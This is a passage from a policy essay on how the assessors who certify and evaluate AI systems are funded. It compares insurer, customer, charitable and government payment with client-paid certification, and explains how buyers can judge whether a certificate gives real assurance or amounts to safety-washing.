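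Nobody has run a clearinghouse for AI, so there is no direct evidence on how one would perform. The nearest working example is the compulsory levy that funds the PCAOB. The levy has protected the board from individual companies but not from politicians. According to a letter by MIAG (2025), which represents investors, the 2025 House bill to abolish the board would also have removed its funding provisions.

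### Insurers that hire the assessors

The AI Frontiers essay against letting developers pick their own assessors proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. A developer would pay a premium to an insurer, which would hire the assessor and use the findings to set the policy's price and conditions. If the developer's AI injured someone, the insurer would pay the damages, up to the policy's limit.

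Factory owners did something similar with steam boilers. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than twenty businessmen founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. It became the first TÜV, as Tech Policy Press recounts. In Connecticut, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling the same combination in 1866. Its engineers regularly inspected the boilers it insured, and it had to pay if they missed a crack and the boiler exploded. TÜV Rheinland, the assessor in the PIP scandal, comes from the same tradition of inspection associations. But it did not insure PIP, so it owed nothing for a ruptured implant unless a court found it at fault.

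An insurer has a reason to want an accurate assessment because its own money is at risk. Suppose a policy covers losses of up to $500 million, and the true chance of a loss that large is 1% a year. The insurer should then expect to pay an average of $5 million a year. If a careless assessor puts the chance at 0.2% and the insurer charges $1.5 million a year, it loses an average of $3.5 million a year. If the assessor instead puts the chance at 3%, the insurer has to ask for more than $15 million a year and probably loses the client to a rival. A developer that hires its own assessor, by contrast, prefers the lowest estimate that people will believe.

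The developer can still shop for an insurer, and the cheapest quote may come from the one that most underestimates the risk. But that insurer has to pay the resulting claims, whereas others bear the losses when a certifier wins a client by being lenient.

Trout (2026) adds in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can correct developers' existing bad incentives. A developer that would go bankrupt after a $10 billion disaster has little financial reason to care whether the damage is $10 billion or $100 billion. Developers also underinvest in safety research because competitors can copy the results, and they risk provoking a public backlash that would hurt the whole industry. An insurer with many AI clients gains from research that makes all of them safer, just as an insurer of a whole neighbourhood gains when fire is less likely to spread from one house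 to the next. Trout works at AIUC, but the research behind the article predates that job.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout accepts that the danger is real but argues that insurance can still reduce harm when companies had too little reason to be careful in the first place. Insurers try to limit moral hazard by monitoring their clients. Those that cover cyberattacks, for example, used to rely on long yearly questionnaires but now continuously scan clients' systems for weaknesses.

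Trout's article draws evidence from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report of the time put it at once in 20,000 years. For a country with 100 reactors, that meant one serious incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. The insurers' estimate was roughly right, even though they had very little data.

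Trout also credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with helping to halve American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers clearly liable. This evidence is weaker because factories changed in many other ways over those two decades.

### Where private insurance runs out

Insurers have few records of past AI losses, which makes policies hard to price. The cyber insurance market began with the same problem. According to the Institute for Law and AI, most organisations did not have to report attacks and kept quiet to protect their reputations, so the first policies mainly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Trout thinks people exaggerate this difficulty for AI, because insurers can cheaply run attack tests like AIUC's, which they could never do with a nuclear plant. He thinks the more serious problem is that AI changes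 quickly, so last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's.

An insurer also wants to reduce claims, which is not always the same as reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written report could be used as evidence of negligence. This made the client less likely to lose in court but more likely to suffer the same attack again. An assessor working for such an insurer might face pressure to leave things out of its report. Trout proposes that lawmakers require disclosure and make developers liable for certain catastrophes even without proof of negligence, since lawyers would then have less to argue about.

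Policy limits are a bigger obstacle. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI can reportedly get about $300 million of cover in total. Anthropic is paying a single settlement of $1.5 billion, five times that amount, from its own funds.

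An insurer has no financial reason to care about damage above the policy's limit. Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $25 million a year, but an insurer with a $50 million limit expects to pay only $250,000. A deeper audit that cost $1 million and halved the risk would prevent an average of $12.5 million of harm a year. But it would save the insurer only $125,000 a year, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. Insurance therefore gives insurers the weakest incentive to prevent the disasters that worry people most about frontier AI.

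Many AI losses can also happen at once. House fires in different cities are mostly unrelated, so an insurer can pay for a few of them from everyone's premiums. But thousands of companies build on the same few models, and CSIS warns that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

Many insurers have responded by trying to avoid covering AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, and that another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Munich Re is one of the exceptions. It insures an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating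 the tool itself, which is close to the boiler model.

A law that required frontier AI developers to carry insurance nobody sold would in effect ban frontier AI. To avoid that, lawmakers would have to set the required cover low enough for insurers to offer it, but a low limit weakens the incentive. They would also have to decide whether a company may insure itself through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks. A developer that did this would again be paying an assessor that answers to it.

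Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If four developers insured each other, each would pay part of the cost of the others' accidents and so would want strict inspections of its rivals. But they would have to trust the mutual's inspectors with secrets valuable to their competitors. If developers refused to form a mutual, the government could make them buy cover and more or less force insurers to provide it through a shared pool. American nuclear power has both a mutual and a pool. In an earlier paper, Trout (2024) proposed that developers of the largest models pay the government directly for disaster cover, at prices that reflect each developer's risk. The government would then replace the insurer and need its own assessors to set the prices. It could bear far larger losses than a private company, though Trout notes that even a government could not pay for an existential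 catastrophe.

### Payment by business customers

If the bank hired the assessor to examine Larkfield's software, the assessor would work for a party that loses money when the software is bad. Evidence from factory audits supports this arrangement, since auditors reported somewhat more violations when the brand paid them than when the supplier did.

When one customer pays for an examination, the others can benefit without paying. Suppose an examination costs $25,000, and 200 banks would each gain $1,000 from knowing the result. Together they would gain $200,000, but no single bank would spend $25,000 to gain $1,000. Credit-rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors but switched to charging issuers in the 1970s. One common explanation is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. The banks could set up a joint fund, and a bank regulator could require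 it, but someone would have to organise this for every kind of software.

Customers also look after their own interests. A bank wants to know whether Larkfield's software will get the bank sued or lead it to hire bad employees. It may care much less about an applicant who never learns why the software rejected her. A bank that mainly wants a document to show in court could prefer a lenient assessor, just as Larkfield might.

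Large customers have more influence. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with stricter requirements for health and defence. A defence ministry has plenty of money and could insist on choosing the assessor. Other customers could also benefit if the ministry published the assessor's findings.

### Charitable funding

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need the developer's money. METR relies on donations and has examined several of the largest developers. According to the levy plan in Tech Policy Press, however, philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support the whole field. A foundation can change its priorities from one year to the next, and an evaluator can't hire specialists for five years on a one-year grant.

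A charity that tests frontier AI has to please its donors, who are often worried about catastrophes. Its evaluators may therefore look harder for signs of deception or help with biological weapons than for everyday faults in customer service. An alarming result also attracts more attention, and perhaps more donations, than a dull one. This bias would run against the developer, so it could partly offset the leniency of assessors paid by developers, but readers can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

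Donors can't buy access to a developer's models, so evaluators such as METR still need the developer's cooperation. Europe has tried to reduce this dependence through its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Developers that sign also have to undergo outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Meta was among the developers that had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

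### Examination by government staff

A government inspector gets the same salary whether a company passes or fails, and the company can't choose a different regulator. There is good evidence that such inspections can work. California's workplace-safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

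Inspections were assigned at random, so the result can't be due to inspectors choosing workplaces that were about to improve anyway. The study is a limited guide to AI, though, because it compares inspection with no inspection and so can't show whether private auditors would have done better or worse. California's inspectors also enforced detailed rules about mostly visible hazards, such as unguarded machines, and could order repairs and impose fines. Government evaluators of AI have no agreed pass mark, and most have no power to punish.

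The American evaluator, part of the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to give the center a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. Even with that budget, it would have to recruit people who could earn several times a government salary at a developer, and staff who expect to join a developer later have a reason to be lenient with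 it now.

The center's role is also mixed. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and mentions voluntary agreements. Because the center needs companies' consent to test their models, it has some of the same problems as METR, even though taxpayers fund it.

Political pressure has been the most visible problem. In April 2026 the center's new director lost the job within days of being hired. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the parent institute took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Over the summer the center stopped publishing its reports on models. Trump administration officials had ordered a pause while the government put a new executive order into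 effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but a reader who sees no report can't tell whether the center found nothing, found something alarming, or never ran the test.

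Britain's AI Security Institute is in a stronger position. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also publishes more about its methods and findings than other governments' evaluators do, though Brundage and colleagues say the amount is still limited. But the British government has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. It wants AI companies to invest in the country, and it will receive up to £200 million in resources from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory is separate from the institute, but if the institute criticised either company, the government would be criticising one of its donors.

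Government examiners can also be too strict. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will get the blame, while few people notice the benefits lost when an official wrongly holds a model back. Drug regulators have faced this criticism for decades.

Evaluating AI at scale is a problem no matter who pays the assessors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier AI at scale. It suggests that the government use organisations with a record of serving the public, for instance by pairing RAND's experience of classified research with the Center for Democracy and Technology's knowledge of civil rights.

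### Rules that leave the client paying

Lawmakers can also let clients keep paying assessors but restrict what both may do. Most of the usual rules protect an assessor after a client has appointed it and do little to stop clients from shopping for a lenient one.

| Rule | What it prevents | Does it stop shopping? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Dismissal of an assessor after a bad report | No, the client still makes the first choice |
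| Compulsory rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | No, the client chooses more often |
| Ban on consulting | Rewards through other contracts | No |
| Disclosure of every engagement | Hiding failed or abandoned attempts | Largely, if buyers look |
| Reports sent directly to the regulator | Burying a bad report | Only if every report goes in and the regulator compares them |

A fixed term and compulsory rotation work best together. In the earlier example, a client that brought in $50,000 of profit a year was worth $500,000 to an assessor that hoped to keep it for good. If the law limits the appointment to three years, the client is worth only about $135,500, so the assessor has much less to lose by being strict. If the client also can't end the contract early, a bad report doesn't reduce the assessor's income from that client before the term ends.

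The levy plan proposes rotating AI assessors and cites British rules for listed companies. EU law similarly requires listed companies, in general, to change their audit firm after ten years, or after up to twenty if they have invited competing bids. A new auditor has to learn the company from scratch, which is a serious drawback when a frontier developer's systems take months to understand. New assessors may also depend more on the developer's explanations in their first year.

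The evidence on rotation is mixed. The factory audits suggest that it helps a little, since teams with a returning auditor reported slightly fewer violations. But Gujarat already had a three-year rotation limit when its auditors were reporting false readings on a large scale, and a factory that had to replace one lenient auditor could hire another.

Bans on consulting are meant to prevent conflicts of interest like Arthur Andersen's, which Enron paid millions for consulting as well as for its audit. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of American public companies may not sell bookkeeping and several other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would have to cover more than advice to apply to an assessor such as Accenture, which is a large customer of the developer it examines. Strausz's warning also applies here, since an assessor with less income to protect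 may have less reason to stay honest.

Disclosure affects shopping more directly. Suppose, in the earlier shopping example, Larkfield fails with three assessors and passes with a fourth. A bank that could see all four results would put the chance that Larkfield's system is safe at about 6%, instead of the 63% it would estimate from the certificate alone. A company that passed at the first attempt would get credit for it.

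For this to work, Larkfield would have to register each engagement before the assessor started, as medical researchers register drug trials so that they can't hide the ones that fail. The rule would also have to cover informal reviews. Otherwise Larkfield could ask four firms for an informal opinion and hire the one that gave the most favorable answer. Even complete disclosure does not stop a client from choosing a firm known to be lenient, although buyers could then compare the firms' pass rates.

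Sending reports to the regulator stops the client from withholding them. In Illinois, officials receive only a copy redacted by the developer, so this benefit is weaker there. The reports also help only if officials read them, which Gujarat's regulator largely did not do under the old system.

Brundage and colleagues recommend several of these rules, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

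### Why Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model

Brundage and colleagues consider replacing client payment with payment by insurers or by business customers in high-stakes sectors, a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy, or a combination of these. They think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. They give particular attention to insurers and regulators because both have more reason than the client to want an accurate result. Trout and AIUC's co-founder Dattani are among the paper's many authors, and their company could gain from insurer-paid audits, though the paper states that its listed authors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

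Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model. They found little evidence on how the alternatives perform and do not think anyone yet knows which would suit frontier AI, so they call for research on the question.

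## How to tell assurance from the sale of certificates

A certificate gives assurance to the extent that unsafe applicants fail to get it. Fees, rules and supervisors matter because they affect how many unsafe applicants get through. A buyer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how that number affects the chance that a certified applicant is safe.

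Suppose the bank believes that 80% of the companies that apply for a certificate sell sound software, and that 99% of those companies pass. Let *f* be the share of unsound applicants that also pass. If Larkfield holds the certificate, the chance that its software is sound is

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × *f*).

If the scheme passes 95% of unsound applicants, a certificate raises the bank's estimate that the applicant is sound from 80% to about 81%, so the bank has learned almost nothing. If the scheme passes only 20% of unsound applicants, the estimate rises to about 95%.

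A scheme that refuses many applicants isn't necessarily informative. If it passed 20% of both sound and unsound companies, a certificate would leave the bank's estimate at 80%.

The result also depends on what the bank means by "sound". An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might catch most companies that manage their AI work badly. But the auditor doesn't test the software, so perhaps 90% of companies with fair hiring software would earn the certificate, along with 85% of those with unfair software. Even if the certificate were excellent evidence of good management, it would then raise the bank's confidence that a company's software is fair only from 80% to about 81%.

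An accreditor could estimate *f* by sending certifiers products with known faults, much as New York's inspectors made undercover visits to garages. If a certifier refused all ten of ten faulty agents, the accreditor could say with 95% confidence that the certifier passes fewer than 26% of such agents. In the bank's example, certified software would then have at least a 94% chance of being sound, provided the planted faults resembled real ones.

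### Signs that an outsider can check

Without such tests, buyers have to judge an assessor from indirect signs, such as whether it ever refuses or withdraws a certificate. Anyone can search Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* for certified clients by company name, certificate number or standard. The bank can use it to confirm that a certificate is genuine, but not to find companies that applied and failed. A researcher who saved a copy every month could see which companies disappeared, though some of them would have merged or moved to another certifier. Even a published refusal rate can mislead. TRUSTe reported that 12% of applicants did not earn its privacy seal, yet sites with the seal were more likely than others to be untrustworthy.

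A certificate's scope is one of the easier things for a buyer to check. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that if the scope is as vague as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer will use. He also suggests looking closely at the tests behind the requirements on safety and effects on society, because a company can meet some of those requirements with documents alone. According to Fin, a certified company receives an audit report with the test results as well as a badge, so a buyer can ask for the report.

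An assessor also needs enough access to find problems and the right to publish them. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. It also calls for each developer to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. If those disagreements stay private, the developer can advertise whichever result it likes best.

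Buyers should also ask whether the client saw the test questions in advance. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, where OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. They point out that such access can invalidate a test even if the developer never trains a model on the material, presumably because the developer can still choose the version that scores best. AVERI, an institute that argues for frontier audits, piloted a way to prevent this. Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

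Financial ties are harder to see, so a buyer will usually have to ask what share of an assessor's income comes from its largest client. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which the Indian accreditor uses to examine certifiers of AI management systems, lists shared resources, contracts and commissions for referring new clients among the possible threats to impartiality. If a consultant recommended the assessor, the buyer could ask whether the assessor paid for the recommendation.

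An assessor that takes no fee can still have ties to the company it examines. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) uses an invented example to criticise the AI Evaluator Forum's rules on independence. A brother and sister found an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's rules miss recent employment and pending job offers, and that they can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model.

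An evaluator that has other work has less reason to fear losing its relationships with developers. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

Accredited ISO certifiers are not allowed to advise the clients they certify. AIUC-1 separates advice from certification less clearly. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes AIUC's staff as first looking for gaps, then helping the client close them, then running the technical tests. Sigman works for Schellman, one of the scheme's auditors. On this account, the help AIUC gave its smallest client was part of the normal process, and AIUC regularly tests systems it has helped repair.

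Back-checks would reveal more than any of these signs, but no AI scheme is known to use them routinely. AIUC repeats its own tests every quarter, which can show that an agent has become worse but not that a test was too easy from the start.

Researchers could also compare certificates with later incidents. They would need the dates and product versions that each certificate covered, and a reliable record of incidents at both certified and uncertified companies. Serious incidents are rare, so this would take a large sample. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they counted smaller faults that affected 20% and 10% of agents, about 200 in each group would be enough.

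### How to read a high pass rate

A high pass rate, even 98%, does not prove that an AI certifier is lenient, though critics would probably say it does. Clients may have fixed their faults before the final audit, and weak companies may never have applied. Repairs are a normal part of AIUC-1. Sensiba, another of its auditors, tells clients that before certification they will fix the vulnerabilities found in testing.

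The three schemes in the table have the same pass rate. All the assessors pass 99% of sound products, but the lenient one passes 95% of unsound products and the strict ones pass 20%.

| Out of 1,000 companies | Lenient assessor | Strict assessor, clients make repairs first | Strict assessor, weak companies don't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound at the final audit | 800 | 990 | 990 |
| Sound and certified | 792 | 980 | 980 |
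| Unsound and certified | 190 | 2 | 2 |
| Pass rate | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Share of certified companies that are sound | 81% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Number that would have failed before any repairs | 18 | 168 | 18 |

The bottom row shows why first results are useful. An assessor that failed 168 companies at first and later passed almost all of them evidently found faults. AIUC may already have this data, since its testers record the first result, the repair and the retest. It could publish the totals without naming any client.

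A lenient assessor and a strict one whose prospective clients with weak products stayed away would both fail only 18 companies, so first results can't distinguish them. Back-checks, in which a second team re-examines certified companies, can reveal the difference. If that team examined 20 companies at random and recognised every unsound product, it would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one among the lenient assessor's clients, and about a 4% chance among the strict assessor's.

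Compulsory audits also help, because weak companies can't opt out. In Illinois, every developer above the law's thresholds will need an audit, so a long run of favourable reports couldn't be due to the worst developers staying out.

A scheme owner could also compare its auditors' pass rates. Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as fellow AIUC-1 auditors. If one of them passed 95% of clients at the first attempt and the others about 80%, the first might be lenient, or it might have better clients. AIUC could find out by sending a different auditor to repeat some of the first one's work.

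Publishing scores, not just passes, would also help. In Gujarat, far too many pollution readings fell just below the legal limit. If an AI scheme allowed an agent to fail 5% of attack tests, and a third of certified agents had failure rates between 4% and 5%, somebody should repeat those tests. The scores alone would not prove cheating, because clients that stop making repairs once they reach the limit could produce the same pattern.

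Retests with new questions would show whether a repair was real. If an agent leaked a customer's address, the client might block only the exact wording that caused the leak and leave the weakness in place. The agent would then pass if the tester repeated the old question but could fail if she rephrased it.

A low pass rate doesn't prove that an assessor is strict. An assessor that also sells repairs, as most of New York's garages do, can profit from failing a sound product. An auditor may also report many minor breaches while avoiding the hardest question, as critics said happened in the audits of Europe's large online platforms.

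### The signs applied to four kinds of examination

The table applies the signs to two certificates that companies can buy today, the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, and an outside evaluation of a frontier model for which the developer pays no fee.

| Sign | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate | Illinois audit | Unpaid frontier evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Are refusals or bad results public?** | Unknown; Schellman's directory covers valid certificates | Unknown | Yes, in a summary and redacted report | Only if someone publishes them |
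| **Who sets the scope?** | The client | The client | The law and the developer's framework | The evaluator, within the access it gets |
| **What can the assessor examine?** | Documents, staff and samples of records | The working agent, policies and technical evidence | Unknown | Whatever the developer allows |
| **Can the assessor publish?** | At LRQA, only if the client agrees | Unknown | Unknown; the developer publishes | Depends on the agreement |
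| **How much income comes from one client?** | Unknown; ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no limit | Unknown | Unknown | No fee, but donors may have interests |
| **Is the work separate from consulting?** | Yes, if the certifier is accredited | For the auditor, yes; for AIUC, no | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Are there back-checks?** | No routine ones; accreditors sample files and watch some audits | AIUC repeats its own tests; outside repeats unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
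| **Has anyone compared results with later incidents?** | No published study | No published study | Too early | No published study |

Buyers can ask about anything that is unknown, and a refusal to answer is also informative. A bank considering an agent with an AIUC-1 certificate could ask for the first test results, details of the repairs and the latest quarterly results. It would learn more about the agent from these than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, even though AIUC's separation of roles is weaker. If the bank mainly wants to know whether the supplier will handle complaints and changes properly, the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more relevant.

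An unpaid evaluation of a frontier model isn't necessarily independent, because the developer still decides who gets access. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". If a developer publishes no outside evaluation of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, readers can't tell whether it considered one unnecessary or feared the result. The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by outside assessors they selected. Illinois developers will also select their own auditors, but the law will require them to have one.

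### What an independent assessor can miss

Most of these signs concern the assessor's independence and diligence. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) also worries about what lawmakers ask assessors to examine. It notes that people disagree about the main risks of AI and can't easily predict how others will use or misuse a system. A careful assessor with no conflict of interest could therefore still carry out the wrong test.

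CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important ways AI creates risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. It gives the example of New York City's hiring audit law, which seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Financial warning signs would not reveal that an audit's scope is too narrow. A New York auditor could have hundreds of clients, sell no consulting and calculate every selection rate correctly, and an employer could still use software that unfairly rejects older applicants, because the audit doesn't have to cover age. A buyer could spot the gap by reading the audit's scope, and records of later harm would show whether the gap mattered.

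Whether assessment protects companies more than people depends largely on whether a certificate gives the company legal protection, as it would have under the early version of California's SB 813. A buyer can't find this out from the assessor's accounts, so lawmakers have to deal with it.

In *Assessing AI*, an earlier CDT report, Bogen (2025) saw particular value in disinterested assessors who face no limits on what they examine or how they describe it. None of the four examinations in the table fully meets that description. Clients choose the scope of both certificates, Illinois developers can redact the auditor's report, and unpaid evaluators need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public.

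### Safety-washing

The essay *Beware safety-washing* defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company prioritizes safety. The word comes from "greenwashing", as when hotels ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, but mainly save on laundry. An AI company might set up a safety team and promote it in the press, but give it little power.

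The essay describes two harms that apply to certificates. People who believe a danger is under control stop preparing for it, and a company that already gets public approval from a label has less reason to do the expensive work the label is supposed to represent.

One reader objected that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The accusation of safety-washing could therefore become a "bludgeon" against anyone who prefers a different approach. The essay's author accepted the point. The test at the start of this section makes the accusation easier to judge for certificates, because a critic has to show that unsafe companies can get the certificate about as easily as safe ones.

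A company's motive for seeking a certificate doesn't determine whether the certificate provides assurance. Larkfield may want one only to impress the bank, but if the assessor is strict, it still has to make its software safer. A company with sincere managers can mislead its customers by advertising a certificate that anyone could have earned. Manheim and colleagues think internal audits are especially prone to becoming safety-washing, and they also doubt the credibility of industry-led audits.

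Another reader, who had studied the Fair Trade movement, reported that when major companies got involved, standards seemed to weaken and weak certification schemes multiplied. The reader recommended having as few competing schemes as possible and limiting, but not eliminating, AI companies' say in safety decisions. The reader called the Fair Trade experience weak evidence about AI, but it is consistent with Lerner and Tirole's model of sellers choosing lenient certifiers.

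Advertising can also overstate what an honest certificate shows. Certified companies can put the AIUC-1 badge in a website footer or in sales material, according to Fin, and BSI tells prospective clients that the certification "builds credibility". AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that its certificate doesn't guarantee safety, but a customer who sees only the badge won't read that. Companies could reduce the problem by linking each badge to a page that lists the agent's name, the model version, the test dates and any exclusions.

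### When a certificate replaces a buyer's own checks

Even an accurate certificate can do harm if people stop doing their own checks because of it. Suppose the bank used to test hiring software before buying it. Its test caught 70% of unsound products and never rejected a sound one. The bank is now considering accepting a certificate instead.

| What the bank relies on | Chance that the software it accepts is unsound |
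|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Its own test | 7% |
| Lenient certificate | 19% |
| Strict certificate | 5% |
| Strict certificate and its own test | 1.5% |

If the bank replaces its own test with the lenient certificate, the chance that it accepts unsound software rises from 7% to 19%. With the strict certificate, the chance falls slightly, to 5%, and the bank saves the cost of testing. Using both its own test and the strict certificate is safest, with a chance of 1.5%, but that figure assumes that the bank and the assessor make unrelated mistakes. If they run the same test, the second check adds little.

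A bank with limited time can use a certificate to decide which tests to run itself. If an AIUC-1 report shows careful attacks on Larkfield's agent but no comparison of older and younger applicants, the bank can focus on testing whether the agent treats applicants differently by age.

A regulator with few inspectors may reasonably visit certified companies less often, since more of them should be safe. But its inspections also help expose false certificates. The assessor in the earlier example had reason to stay honest only if the chance of exposure was at least 5.6%. If that chance starts at 8% and the regulator halves its visits because it trusts the certificates, the chance could fall to about 4%, and the assessor would then gain by being lenient. The regulator could save most of the inspectors' time and still discourage leniency by choosing some certified companies at random for a full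 inspection, without telling the assessors which ones.
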